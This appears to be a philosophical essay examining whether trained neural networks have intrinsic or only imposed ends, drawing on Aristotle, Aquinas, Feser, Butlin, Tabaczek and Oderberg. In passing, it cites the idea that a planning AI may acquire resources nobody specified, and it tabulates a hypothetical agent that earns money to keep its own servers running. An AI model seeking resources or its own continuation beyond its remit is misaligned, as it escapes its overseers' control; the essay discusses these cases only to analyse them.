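# Intrinsic and imposed ends in machine learning systems

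## What is the difference between having an end and being given one?

Teleology is the study of ends. An end, or *telos* in Greek, is what a thing or activity is for or directed towards. Health can be the end of taking a walk, and washing dishes is the end of a dishwasher. Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition divide ends by where they come from. A thing has an intrinsic end because of what it is, regardless of what anyone wants from it. It has an imposed end only because a maker or user directs it towards that end. A dishwasher's end is imposed because, as Koons notes in *Design and Teleology*, it depends on the intentions of the people who design and use the machine.

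Thomists, philosophers who follow Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who drew on Aristotle, hold that every machine, like a dishwasher, has only the ends people give it. Machine learning makes this claim harder to assess because engineers do not write out a trained system's behavior line by line. One reply is that training works rather like natural selection and can give a system functions that no engineer put there.

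### Nature and art

Aristotle, in *Physics (Selections)*, Book II, chapter 1, divides things into those that exist by nature and those that exist from other causes. Animals and their parts, plants, and the simple bodies (for him, earth, fire, air and water) exist by nature. All of these have an inner principle of motion and rest, meaning that the source of their moving, growing, shrinking or altering lies in them. A bed or a coat has no such source so far as it is a bed or a coat, but only so far as it is made of natural material, which is why a wooden bed rots.

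Aristotle reports a thought experiment from Antiphon in which someone plants a bed in the ground. If the rotting wood sends up a shoot, the shoot will be wood and not a bed. Antiphon concluded that a thing's real nature is its material and that the carpenter's arrangement is incidental. Aristotle draws a different conclusion from the example. Human beings, unlike beds, come from others of their kind, so in living things the form is more properly called "nature" than the material is.

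Aristotle would not readily accept a self-repairing machine as a counterexample, as his case of a doctor who cures himself shows. The doctor's recovery starts from inside him, but being a patient is not what gives him the art of medicine. He merely happens to be both doctor and patient. Aristotle allows that some products of art may cause changes in themselves, but he denies that they have a nature, because the source of change does not belong to them in virtue of what they are.

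Feser (2023), in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, replaces the bed with a liana vine. The vine sinks roots, draws up water and grows towards the canopy, and all of these tendencies arise within it. In the example, Tarzan ties some living vines into a hammock. The vines have no tendency of their own to hold up a sleeping man, and the hammock keeps its shape only as long as Tarzan reties loose vines and prunes new growth. Because the vines stay alive, the same plant has intrinsic ends as a vine and an imposed end as part of a hammock.

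Later in the story, Tarzan forgets the hammock, the vines die, and the tangle drops to the ground, where it happens to stop water from running between the trees. The heap works like a dam, but on Feser's account it is not one, because nobody built it for that purpose. It only appears to have an end. An effect is therefore not an intrinsic end merely because nobody intended it. Anyone who credits a neural network with ends of its own has to explain how the network differs from the heap.

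People can also impose an end on an object without shaping it. In the comments under Feser's essay, a reader asks how a rock hammered down to throwing size could differ from one that natural forces broke to the same size. The reply is that flying through the air to kill rabbits is not part of either rock's nature, and that whoever picks one up for that purpose imposes the end.

### Substantial and accidental form

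The idea of an inner source rests on hylomorphism, a theory of what makes a thing one thing, which holds that physical substances are composed of matter and form. In *On the Principles of Nature*, Aquinas distinguishes two sorts of form. A substantial form makes a thing exist as the kind of thing it is, as when a new human being comes to be. An accidental form makes something that already exists be a certain way, as when a man turns pale. The shape of a bronze statue is an accidental form, because the bronze was already fully bronze before the sculptor worked on it. Aquinas generalises that all artificial forms are accidental, because art works only on what nature has already completed.

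Stump, in *Aquinas* (2003), offers an easier way to distinguish accidental from substantial forms, by what remains when the form is removed. A thing that loses an accidental form is still the same complete thing. If it loses its substantial form and no other replaces it, nothing actual remains, because a substantial form organises prime matter, which is matter considered without any form and which never exists alone. A substance therefore has exactly one substantial form, and fastening substances together does not produce another substance. When a barnacle attaches itself to a starfish, they remain two animals, with the new property of being fastened together. An axe is likewise a metal thing and a wooden thing fastened together, and Stump concludes that no artefact is a substance.

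Feser looks for a thing's substantial form in its powers. A vine, he holds, has powers beyond the sum of those of its cells and molecules, whereas the powers of Tarzan's vine hammock are just those of the vines plus his intention to use them as a hammock. A thing's intrinsic ends follow from its substantial form and can be seen when it exercises those irreducible powers. Feser puts computers in the same category as the hammock.

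It is debatable whether Aristotle himself would have drawn the line so sharply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Form vs. Matter*, he often uses houses and other artefacts as examples but does not regard them as substances properly speaking. Papandreou (2023), in *Artefacts as Hylomorphic Compounds*, argues that for Aristotle artefacts do have forms and come into being in the full sense, whereas Aquinas would see some material acquiring a new property. If Papandreou is right, a Thomist who says that all artificial forms are accidental needs to defend the claim with Aquinas's reasons rather than just cite Aristotle.

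A vine does not need a mind to have an end. Aquinas says that every agent tends towards some end, but that only agents with alternatives need to know their end. He borrows Avicenna's example of a practised guitar player, who does not deliberate over each pluck of the strings. If a person can act for an end without deliberating, so can a plant. A plant "intends" an end only in the sense that it has a natural inclination towards it.

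### How training works

A neural network is a large arithmetical formula. It takes in numbers, which may stand for an image or a stretch of text, and gives out other numbers, and the result depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the formula. Engineers do not set the weights by hand. They choose a loss, which is a rule that turns the network's output into a single number measuring how bad the output was. A computer then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and does so again for example after example. The direction comes from the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises:

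new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number, which the engineers also choose, that scales the size of the step.

A network with one weight, *w*, predicts *wx* from an input *x*. If the loss is the squared error, (*wx* − target)², its gradient is 2(*wx* − target)*x*. With *x* = 1, a target of 1 and *w* = 0.5, the prediction is 0.5, the loss is 0.25 and the gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −1. The gradient is negative, so raising the weight will lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.16. A second step brings the weight to 0.68, and after ten steps it is about 0.95.

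People chose the target, the loss and the learning rate here, but nobody chose 0.68. In a network this small, anyone can work out what value the weight will approach, but in a large one the developers do not know what most of the weights will end up doing. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, a newspaper extract from his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) calls current AI systems more "cultivated" than "built", since developers create a framework within which the intelligence "grows". He does not think this makes them like the vine, because their learning, he writes, is statistical adaptation to data and feedback and implies no inner growth.

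Aquinas distinguishes the end of making a knife, which is the form of the knife, from the end of the knife itself, which is cutting. Similarly, the end of a training run is a set of weights with a low loss, while the resulting network may be for translating letters or sorting photographs.

In next-word pretraining, a language model predicts the next word in a text, and the training process compares that prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's weights. The feedback always includes the right answer, and the model's predictions never affect the text it receives next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number, called the reward, that scores what the system has just done without giving the right answer. Because the system's outputs change the situation it meets next, it can learn actions that increase the reward several steps later.

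### Functions and goals

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) uses the difference between having an end and being given one to separate functions from goals. A function is what a part or device is for, while a goal is what an agent pursues. People confuse the two because each sets a standard of success. A heart that pumps weakly performs its function badly, but it has no goal because it is not an agent.

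Like the heart, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has a function. It labels pictures, but its labels don't influence which picture comes next. Butlin contrasts it with a system that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, with the game score as its reward. That system can learn to make a move that gains nothing immediately but leads to a position where points are available, and its training favours the move for that reason. Butlin therefore counts the game player, but not AlexNet, as an agent with a goal, in a deliberately minimal sense of "agent".

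On this view, whether a system has a goal depends on how it was trained, not only on how it behaves. If engineers trained a network to imitate every move of the game player, Butlin would still say that the copy has no goal, because its training never responded to the results of the moves. A language model trained only to predict the next word would not count as an agent either. But developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards, and it is an open question whether the resulting model is an agent.

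A goal in Butlin's sense may still be an imposed end. The game-playing system pursues points because people made the score its reward, and one can accept that it really pursues them without accepting that it has a nature.

### What hangs on having a nature

In its simplest form, the Thomist position is that a machine is an arrangement of existing materials, that this arrangement is an accidental form, and that any purpose the machine has comes from someone directing it to that purpose. On this view, training is another way of arranging materials. The reply is that training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others, much as natural selection preserved hearts that pumped. If that history gave the heart its function, which philosophers call an etiological function, then a similar history gives parts of a network functions too. Butlin draws this parallel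 but concedes that it is imperfect.

The quarrel matters outside metaphysics mainly because of how personhood has been defined. Boethius, a Roman philosopher of the early sixth century, defined a person as an individual substance with a rational nature, and Aquinas defends the definition in *The Divine Persons*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*. "Substance" excludes a hand, which is only a part of something. "Rational nature" picks out substances that have dominion over their acts and are not just acted upon. If no artefact is a substance, a machine cannot be a person under this definition, even if it converses or proves theorems as well as any human being, because it would lack the kind of unity and nature that the definition requires.

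Performance has some relevance for a Thomist, however. Aquinas says in the same article that a thing's proper accidents, the properties characteristic of its kind, are effects of its substantial form and reveal it. A power that no arrangement of parts could explain would therefore be evidence of a substantial form. Thomists deny that the performances of machines show such a power.

Aquinas also considers an objection to the word "nature" in the definition of a person. If a nature is a principle of movement, as in the *Physics*, then God and the angels, who do not move, could not be persons. He answers that the word first meant birth, then the inner source of any movement, and then a thing's essence, which its form completes. The definition of a person, he says, uses this last sense. So a robot's ability to move on its own does not help qualify it as a person. It would need a form that makes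 it one thing of a kind.

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes statutes in Idaho and Utah that stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising artificial intelligence, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons. Legal personhood differs from personhood as Boethius defined it, since companies are legal persons without being rational substances.

### Three meanings of "its own end"

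Saying that a network has an end of its own may mean that nobody intended the end, that it comes from the network's nature, or that it serves the network's own good. These meanings are easy to confuse because they often seem to coincide in living things, but in other cases they differ.

An end can come from a thing's own nature even if someone intended it. Aquinas believed that God gave natural things their ends, but that those ends are still intrinsic to them. Koons explains that these claims are compatible because "intrinsic" doesn't mean designed, and we can say without contradiction that a thing has an intrinsic purpose and no designer. Aquinas argues separately for a designer, as the best explanation of why unintelligent things have such purposes.

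Behaviour that nobody intended can come from an imposed end. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment. Once a builder decides on a house, bricks and beams become necessary, whether or not the builder has thought about them. Likewise, if engineers reward long-range planning and then run the system where resources are scarce, the system may need to acquire resources to do its task, even though no one specified this. Fourie regards this need as a consequence of the imposed end rather than an intrinsic end.

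An end can come from a thing's own nature without benefiting that thing. Koons counts the power of electrons to repel one another as intrinsic teleology, but it is hard to see how repelling benefits an electron. The vine does benefit when its roots draw up water, because the water keeps it alive. Aristotle remarks that "that for the sake of which" has two senses just after observing that we use everything as if it were there for our sake, so he is presumably distinguishing what a thing aims at from whom it benefits.

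Whether a trained network has ends of its own depends on what "ends of its own" means. A Thomist can accept, without changing their view, that training gives parts of a network functions that no engineer intended. To show that those functions come from the network's nature, a critic needs an argument about what makes the network one thing. Even a network with functions that nobody chose might not benefit from performing them.

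## Why do Thomists hold that machines have only imposed ends?

Feser's case against machines having ends of their own rests on the ideas of substantial form and irreducible power. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A thing has intrinsic ends only if it has a substantial form, because intrinsic ends follow from that form.
2. A thing has a substantial form only if it has powers that do not reduce to the powers of its parts.
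3. A computer's powers reduce to those of its parts, together with the intentions of the people who design and use it.
4. A computer therefore has no substantial form.
5. It therefore has no intrinsic ends and, in Aristotle's sense, no nature. Any end it has as a computer is an imposed end.

Feser (2014), in *Welcome to the machine*, treats a watch much as Aristotle treats a bed: the material is natural, but the object made from it is not. The same would apply to a computer and the copper in it. The argument therefore allows a machine to contain many things with intrinsic ends, and denies only that the machine, as a machine, has a further one.

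Thomists also hold that intrinsic ends are very common. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser distinguishes at least five levels of them. The lowest is the tendency of a cause towards its usual effect, as phosphorus in a match head tends towards flame. Above that come inorganic cycles such as the water cycle, then plant life, animal life and human thought. So a Thomist who denies that a computer has intrinsic ends is saying that, as a computer, it lacks even the kind of end that phosphorus has, which is a stronger claim than that it isn't alive.

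The premise about a computer's powers combines a physical claim with a claim about meaning. The first is that a computer's parts together produce all of its physical effects, such as moving charges and lighting up a screen. The second is that these effects count as calculating or translating only because of what people intend. Mind Matters' *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys* (2019) quotes a post in which Feser explains that computers exploit a match between logical relations and causal ones. For instance, an AND gate is a circuit that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If people take a high voltage to mean "true", the output is "true" exactly when both inputs are, as with "and" in logic. Feser thinks that the logic comes from the people, and that without its designers' intentions, a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, is just sticks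 moving around. He sees no difference in principle between those sticks and the currents in an electronic computer.

### Borrowed meanings and borrowed ends

Feser finds support for this in the philosopher of mind John Searle's work on intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something. The thought that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is about the Eiffel Tower. So is the sentence that expresses it, but only because English speakers use those marks to express that thought. Searle says that the thought has intrinsic intentionality and the sentence has derived intentionality. People also talk as if things were about or aimed at something when they are not, as when they say that water wants to get to the bottom of a hill. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and regards it as a convenient fiction.

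Feser matches these with Aristotle's division of physical objects into substances, artefacts and aggregates. An aggregate is a mere collection, like the heap of dead vines that happened to stop water.

| Where the directedness comes from | In Searle | In Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| It is built in | Intrinsic intentionality, as in a thought | A substance, such as a living vine |
| A mind lends it | Derived intentionality, as in a sentence | An artefact, such as a hammock |
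| It is only apparent | As-if intentionality, as in water that "wants" to run downhill | An aggregate, such as the heap that works like a dam |

Both columns involve directedness. A thought is directed towards what it is about, and a vine towards drawing up water. Only the thought is mental, so the parallel doesn't imply that plants have minds. In both columns, what is borrowed depends on what is built in. Sentences would mean nothing without thoughts, and nobody could make a hammock without vines or some other natural material.

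Both traditions can then object in the same way to the idea that the mind is a computer. Searle would say that its proponents attribute intrinsic intentionality to something that has only the derived kind, and an Aristotelian would say that they confuse an artefact with a substance. The two traditions disagree about computation itself, which Searle argues exists only relative to an observer. Feser (2017), in *Science, computers, and Aristotle*, holds that we can intelligibly speak of computation in brains and genomes, but only if Aristotle's philosophy of nature is correct.

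The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted something like the parallel but rejected both sides of it, opposing Searle and Aristotle. As Feser reports his view, the physical facts don't settle what a thought means or whether the heart's function is to pump blood. Dennett took the physical facts to be all the facts, so he concluded that nothing settles these questions. Feser agrees that the physical facts alone don't fix what a thought means, but he infers that thought isn't physical. On hearts, he replies that biology can't do without teleology.

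An awkward consequence of the parallel with Searle is that, if a network isn't a substance, any function it acquires in training without anyone intending it is merely apparent, like that of the heap. No mind gave the network that function, and only a substance can have a function built in. Someone who thinks that training confers real functions will answer that the table is missing a row, because a history of selection can give a thing a function without a mind or a substantial form. The parallel illustrates Feser's categories, but it can't show that they cover every case.

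### Machine learning as stage magic

In an article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks claim that AI already has human-level intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) replies that their definition is too broad to distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, and that they mistake the effects of intelligence for intelligence itself.

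Feser holds that intelligence consists of the linked abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or language follows from those abilities, much as water is clear and liquid at room temperature because it is H2O. Heavy water is also clear and liquid at room temperature, but it has a different essence. Similarly, a machine could have the skills without the intelligence that produces them in us.

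Feser thinks we already know this because we know how the machines work. He compares AI with the stage magic of Penn and Teller, who use sleight of hand and illusion. Those methods could not produce real magic even if it existed, and improving a trick only makes the imitation more convincing. He argues that AI is also an imitation, because engineers design it to simulate the products of intelligence by means that require no intelligence. He applies this argument to machine learning as much as to older kinds of program.

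The means in question is the processing of symbols by their physical properties. The letters "love" on a page usually express the concept of love, so a program that responds only to the letters can often produce what a person who grasped the concept would write. The match is imperfect because a writer can convey love without using the word, and Feser says this is why programs sometimes make mistakes. More data may fix the mistakes, but he denies that it could add any grasp of meaning. He regards this as a conceptual point about the methods, not as the best explanation of some evidence, so an impressive new test result would not change his mind. Chapter nine of *Immortal Souls* (2024), his treatise on human nature, contains the longer academic version of the argument.

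The comparison with stage magic supports the premise that a computer's powers reduce to those of its parts and the intentions of its users. A chatbot that really understood a sentence would have a power that no transistor has and that didn't come from its users, and Feser wants to show that it has no such power.

To show this, Feser assumes that a process sensitive only to the physical properties of symbols can't give rise to a grasp of meaning, which many of his opponents deny. A materialist will point out that neurons also respond only to chemicals and voltages, yet people understand English. Feser can reply that human thought isn't a physical process, as he has argued separately. But then his case depends on that separate argument, and the comparison with Penn and Teller adds little to it.

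The comparison with conjuring also fits trained networks imperfectly. Penn and Teller know how their tricks work, whereas the developers of a large network know how they trained it but often don't know how it arrives at its answers. Trying to make an imitation also doesn't guarantee that the result will be one. A chemist who tried to make a substitute for water and ended up with H2O would have made water. Feser could answer that any method a network learns still processes symbols by their physical properties. That is a fair reply, but it relies again on the assumption about meaning.

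Even if the argument succeeds in showing that a network understands nothing, it doesn't show that all the network's ends are imposed. A vine understands nothing either, yet Feser holds that it has intrinsic ends. To conclude that a network has only imposed ends, he needs the broader claim that none of its powers is irreducible.

### Could learning produce something new?

*Virtuous AI?* (Tabaczek, 2024), which belongs to the same tradition, looks more closely at learning. Tabaczek deliberately defines virtue thinly, as a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power, which helps the agent grow towards perfection. He imagines a program that corrects text using a general dictionary and learns to recognise words that the dictionary lacks, or patterns in the irregular verbs that users type. He says one could argue that this is a new, emergent disposition that makes the program better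 at correcting text. This disposition may be irreducible in itself even if the designers planned for it.

Feser treats irreducible powers as the mark of a substantial form, so this would seem to count strongly in the program's favour. Tabaczek nevertheless concludes that an AI system's ends are extrinsic. He classes its behaviour as "teleonomy", a term the biologist Ernst Mayr favoured for behaviour directed by a program. In a footnote he grants that emergent dispositions in AI might be rudimentary cases of Aristotelian teleology, but answers that they depend on ends that engineers introduced, and that AI systems are in any case sophisticated aggregates of parts, with only accidental unity.

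The answer that the dispositions depend on engineers is the weaker of the two, at least for anyone who agrees with Feser that whether people had a hand in making something is a secondary issue. New dog breeds and water synthesised in a laboratory have substantial forms even though people produced them on purpose, while a pile of stones at the bottom of a hill has none, even if nobody put it there.

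Tabaczek's point about aggregates is more promising, but it is hard to combine with an irreducible property unless he means something weaker by "irreducible" than Feser does. The word "teleonomy" doesn't separate machines from living things either. Mayr used it in evolutionary biology, and Tabaczek quotes a passage in which Mayr writes that action based on an individual's genetic code is neither more nor less purposive than the actions of a suitably programmed computer. Tabaczek's main reason for denying that a machine could think as people do is that the human intellect belongs to an immaterial soul, which can't develop from a purely material base. He still allows that machines without minds might have "machine-based" virtues.

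### What would an irreducible power be?

*Aristotle God and the Quantum*, an essay on Aristotle and modern physics, describes some composite things as having a nature that does not reduce to the natures and spatial relationships of their parts, whereas a heap reduces completely. Including spatial relationships matters because almost any arrangement can do things that its parts can't do separately. A brick house can keep out the rain, which a pile of the same bricks can't do, but Thomists still consider the house an accidental arrangement.

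The same thing happens in very small networks. Suppose that a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and 0 if it doesn't. No single unit of this kind can compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then *a* and *b* must each be at least *t*, so that either input alone can set the unit off. The threshold must be above 0, so that the unit stays off when both inputs are 0. But then *a* + *b* is at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Three units can do the job together:

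- A outputs 1 if *x* + *y* is at least 1.
- B outputs 1 if *x* + *y* is at least 2.
- C outputs 1 if A − B is at least 1.

If only *x* is 1, then A gives 1 and B gives 0, so C gives 1. If *x* and *y* are both 1, then A and B both give 1, so C gives 0. None of the three units could compute this function alone, but together they can, and this follows from what each unit does and how they connect.

Even in a large network, the weights, the input and any random numbers fix the output, and anyone with enough time and paper could work it out. Engineers may be unable to predict before training that a network will learn to translate Welsh, and afterwards they may be unable to explain in a few sentences how it does so. The ability is hard to derive but still reducible, because running the network amounts to carrying out the derivation. Unpredictable abilities are therefore no evidence of a substantial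 form in Feser's sense.

It is harder to describe what would be evidence of an irreducible power. If a network's chips began to give results that neither its arithmetic nor the physics of its parts could account for, engineers would look for a fault. The power might instead be something other than an output, such as understanding or consciousness. But then nobody could tell from a record of what the network did whether it had the power, since the arithmetic would already account for every word it produced. Readers who commented on Feser's reply to the *Nature* article asked whether there is any specific thing a computer could never do because it lacks intelligence. There need not be any such thing if the power makes no difference to the output.

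So Feser's premise seems to hold for networks as long as "irreducible" has this demanding sense. But he uses the same test to decide what does have a substantial form. He holds that plastic plausibly passes because it has irreducible causal powers, and he says the same of glass and Styrofoam. A chemist, though, would explain plastic's flexibility by its long molecular chains and the forces between them, which sounds much like an explanation by parts and arrangement. If that explanation succeeds, plastic fails the demanding test. If a looser test counts a power as irreducible whenever none of the parts has it, plastic passes, but so does the network of three units.

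A reader of the same essay identified part of this difficulty. He could understand an "unreduced" power, one that isn't in fact the combined effect of several substances. But he thought an irreducible power would require that no group of substances could ever produce the same effect, which is much harder to establish. Mechanical explanation can't decide the matter, if Aristotle is any guide. In a critical review of *Aristotle's Revenge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer complains that Feser neglects Aristotle's own interest in mechanics and notes that Aristotle or an early follower wrote the oldest surviving textbook on the subject.

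Thomists can reply by denying that the parts of a true substance are things in their own right. Feser (2011), in *Nature versus art*, says that organisms, unlike watches, don't have parts with substantial forms of their own. If a vine's molecules aren't separate substances while they belong to the vine, its powers can't be the sum of theirs. This reply risks circularity because it requires us to know whether a thing is one substance before we can say that its powers are irreducible, when we were supposed to use its powers to find out whether it is one substance.

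One way to avoid the circle is to compare how the parts behave inside and outside the whole. Hydrogen burns, but the hydrogen in water doesn't, which is some reason to think that combining with oxygen changes what it is. A transistor, however, responds to a voltage in a computer much as it does on a test bench. Training doesn't change this, because it alters only the numbers that the hardware stores. By this comparison, a trained network is still an arrangement, which gives Feser's claim about computers more support than the word "irreducible" alone does.

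### If God gave the vine its ends

Aquinas held that the ends of natural things are intrinsic even though God gave them. But God's giving a vine its end looks rather like Tarzan's giving a hammock its end. If an end is imposed whenever an intelligent maker gives it, then the vine's end of growing towards the canopy is as much imposed as the hammock's end of holding up a sleeper, and machines no longer differ from natural things in the way the argument requires.

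Feser once answered that natural objects aren't artefacts, so God isn't related to them as an artificer. Gaine, a Dominican theologian at Blackfriars in Oxford, replies in *God is an Artificer* that a follower of Aquinas shouldn't say this. He cites the Letter to the Hebrews and the Wisdom of Solomon, which apply the Greek word for a craftsman, *technites*, to God and to divine Wisdom. He also quotes Aquinas, who compares God's relation to creatures with an artificer's relation to artefacts and says that natural things are, in a certain way, God's artefacts.

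Gaine defends the view that the vine's ends are intrinsic by distinguishing divine from human making. Human craftsmen give only accidental forms, whereas God makes things out of nothing and gives them their substantial forms and their whole existence. Aquinas contrasts God, who gives created agents their forms and keeps them in being, with a workman who uses an axe but may not have given it its form. A divine artefact can have an intrinsic end because its maker gave it the nature from which the end follows.

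Gaine doesn't think this commits him to the argument of William Paley, who reasoned from the design of a watch to a designer of nature. Paley, as Thomists read him, treats an organism as if it were a watch, with ends that come from outside. In Gaine's version, we can reason from the imposed ends of artefacts to their human makers, and from the intrinsic ends of natural things to God.

Gaine and Feser disagree less than they first appear to. Feser had already accepted that natural things are God's artefacts, if this means only that God creates them according to patterns in his own mind. He rejects the idea that God makes them as a watchmaker makes watches, by rearranging things that already have natures. He says this no more limits God's power than the fact that God does not make circles out of crooked lines. When a critic asked how God could have formed a man from dust, Feser answered that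 the matter would lose the form of dust and take on the form of a man, without any engineering.

Feser answers the objection more fully in *Aristotle's Revenge*, in a general discussion of teleology rather than a reply to Gaine. He says that the divine intellect is the ultimate source of a natural thing's ends, while the thing's substantial form is their proximate, or immediate, source. We can therefore tell that an acorn is directed towards becoming an oak by studying acorns, whether or not we believe in God.

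This answer works, but it limits what a Thomist can say about machines. If the vine's ends are intrinsic even though God intended them, then the fact that engineers intended a network's ends doesn't by itself make those ends imposed. That depends on whether the engineers produced a thing with a substantial form. A critic could go further and use Feser's distinction to argue that the engineers are the ultimate source of what a network does and its weights are the proximate source.

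A Thomist should reply that being a proximate source isn't enough. The knots in Tarzan's hammock are the proximate source of its ability to hold him up, but they are still an accidental arrangement of vines. The weights would have to belong to a substantial form. The only available test for that is whether the network has irreducible powers, so the theological objection leads back to that question.

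### The argument from training

No Thomist seems to have published a direct answer to the claim that training gives networks functions as natural selection gave them to hearts. The closest is Tabaczek's footnote, which traces emergent dispositions back to the engineers. *AI/ML chatbots souls or transformers less than meets the eye*, a Thomistic paper from 2023, examines how neural networks work, but its question is whether chatbots' composition and linguistic performance show that they have immaterial souls. This leaves the claim about functions unanswered, because a network could have functions without having a soul, as a heart valve does.

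Feser's work suggests how a Thomist might respond. Feser (2015), in *Aristotle watches Blade Runner*, argues that we can know the ends of a true substance without knowing its remote origins. For example, we can see what roots are for by watching what mature, healthy trees do. If ends depend on what a thing is now, a history of training can't create them. Two networks with the same weights would either both have intrinsic ends or both lack them, even if training had produced one set of weights and luck the other.

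This response would not satisfy someone who thinks that hearts have their functions because of natural selection, since on that theory history determines function. The disagreement about networks therefore depends on a disagreement about hearts. If pumping is the heart's function because of past selection, then a part can have a function that nobody imposed and that doesn't come from a substantial form, and the first premise of Feser's argument is false, at least for functions. If the heart is for pumping because of the kind of animal it belongs to, then training won't give a network intrinsic ends, however closely it resembles selection.

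## Can a machine act on itself for its own sake?

Thomists also distinguish vines from machines by where an activity starts, where it ends and what it benefits. This distinction doesn't seem to depend on whether a thing's powers are irreducible.

### Heating a pot and feeding a plant

When a fire heats a pot, the action passes from one thing to another, which philosophers call transient causation. A plant takes in water, light and carbon dioxide, makes sugar, and uses the sugar to grow and repair its tissues. This process starts in the plant and changes the plant itself, so it is called immanent causation, from a Latin word for remaining within. The plant's parts still act on one another by transient causation, but the process as a whole is immanent.

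The philosopher Oderberg (2025), in *What is life?*, uses this distinction to define life. A living thing, he holds, is one that has the power of immanent causation, and he means an activity that meets three conditions:

- It starts in the thing.
- It ends in the same thing.
- It serves that thing's own perfection.

"Perfection" here means being alive, healthy, intact and working well. The thing does not have to know that it is doing itself good, so bacteria and plants qualify.

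The condition about perfection matters most, because many lifeless things meet the other two. Tugby (2020), in *Organic Powers*, notes that metaphysicians often use "immanent causation" for any causation that stays within one object. David Armstrong's example was a radioactive atom, which decays without anything outside setting it off. A spaceship coasting through empty space keeps moving because of its inertia. An erupting volcano also changes itself, but Oderberg would say it doesn't erupt for its own sake.

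### Life as the capacity for mistakes

A biologist can observe where a process starts and ends, but it is less obvious how to observe that it happens for the organism's sake. Oderberg therefore adds an operational definition, which gives experimenters something to test. He adapts a remark by the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem and proposes that life is what can make mistakes. A mistake, in his sense, is behaviour that departs from a standard of correctness for an organism in its environment, by threatening its ability to get on there.

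- *Behaviour.* The organism has to do something. An animal that lightning strikes has suffered what Oderberg calls a mere failure.
- *A standard of correctness for the organism.* No proton ever went the wrong way in a particle accelerator, except relative to what a physicist expected.
- *In its environment.* A bird that shows off its bright feathers to a possible mate is doing well. If only a predator is watching, the same display is a mistake.
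- *A threat to getting on.* The harm need not happen. A bird that displays in front of a predator and then fights it off has still made a mistake.

Mistakes also differ from malfunctions, which are breakdowns such as sickness. A healthy hen may mistakenly try to hatch a golf ball because hens can't tell golf balls from eggs.

When a translation program seems to make a mistake by picking the wrong word, the standard of correctness is ours, and the wrong word doesn't make it any harder for the program to keep running.

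Oderberg doesn't think physics could supply such standards. He imagines a demon that knows every physical and chemical fact about an animal looking for prey. The animal goes the wrong way, then wanders, then finds its prey and eats it. Oderberg argues that the demon couldn't tell from those facts alone which route was wrong, which was neutral and which was right. He concludes that correctness is something real beyond the physics. This makes the test hard to use on machines. If he is right, an engineer couldn't tell whether a robot had ever made a mistake from a complete physical record of its movements. We would first have to decide whether things can go well or badly for the robot, which is what the test was supposed to help us decide.

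### Four machines

Oderberg says little about machines directly. He considers the objection that some computers maintain their own operating systems, and replies that computers are artefacts whose ends are programmed by people, so whatever a computer seems to do for itself it really does for us. Without people, he adds, there would be no self-maintenance by computers, only inorganic things without purposes. The table applies his three conditions to four cases.

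| Machine | Does the activity start in it? | Does it end in it? | Does it serve the machine's own good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network whose weights change during training | No, unless the training program counts as part of the network | Yes | No; it lowers a loss that people chose |
| A program that repairs its own files | Yes, once it is running | Yes | No, on Oderberg's view, because it serves the users |
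| An agent that earns money to pay for its servers | Largely | Only in part, since the money maintains equipment that others share | No, on Oderberg's view, because people gave it the aim of surviving |
| A robot that replaces its own parts | Yes | Yes | No, on Oderberg's view, because the robot is an artefact |

### Does a network change itself?

The one-weight network described earlier produced only the predictions. A separate piece of software, the optimiser, used the gradient to calculate each new weight and wrote it over the old one. Without an optimiser, the weight would have stayed at its starting value of 0.5. Likewise, the weights of most language models in public use stay the same however many questions people ask them.

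The gradient depends on a network's current weights, so those weights affect how the network changes. This does not show that the network changes itself, just as the effect of a pot's thickness on how fast it heats up does not show that the pot heats itself.

We could instead count the optimiser as part of the system. The change would then start and end in the same thing, but only in the way that Aristotle's doctor cures himself, since the optimiser and the network just happen to be running together. Engineers can swap one optimiser for another halfway through training, or delete it afterwards and keep the network. In a brain, by contrast, much of the machinery of learning lies in the cells that change. An artificial system that never stopped learning, with its learning rule permanently built in, would be more like a brain in this respect.

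Even the larger system doesn't seem to change for its own good. Suppose the engineers set the target at 0 instead of 1 and leave everything else alone. At *w* = 0.5 the gradient is now 2 × (0.5 − 0) × 1 = 1, so the next weight is 0.4. Further steps bring the weight closer to 0, and a network with a weight of 0 outputs 0 for every input. The optimiser would make the network useless by the same procedure that made it accurate, and the loss would fall just as smoothly.

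Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion without Thomist premises. They draw on enactive theories of the mind, which hold that organisms perceive by acting and that things matter to an organism because it has to maintain itself. They ask whether a system can judge its own behaviour, and whether the standard for that judgement comes from the system itself. A network that learns from labelled examples meets neither condition, since people supply the labels. A control system, such as a thermostat, continuously measures how far it is from a target that someone else sets. A reinforcement learning agent can judge how well a whole course of action turned out, but only by a reward that people define.

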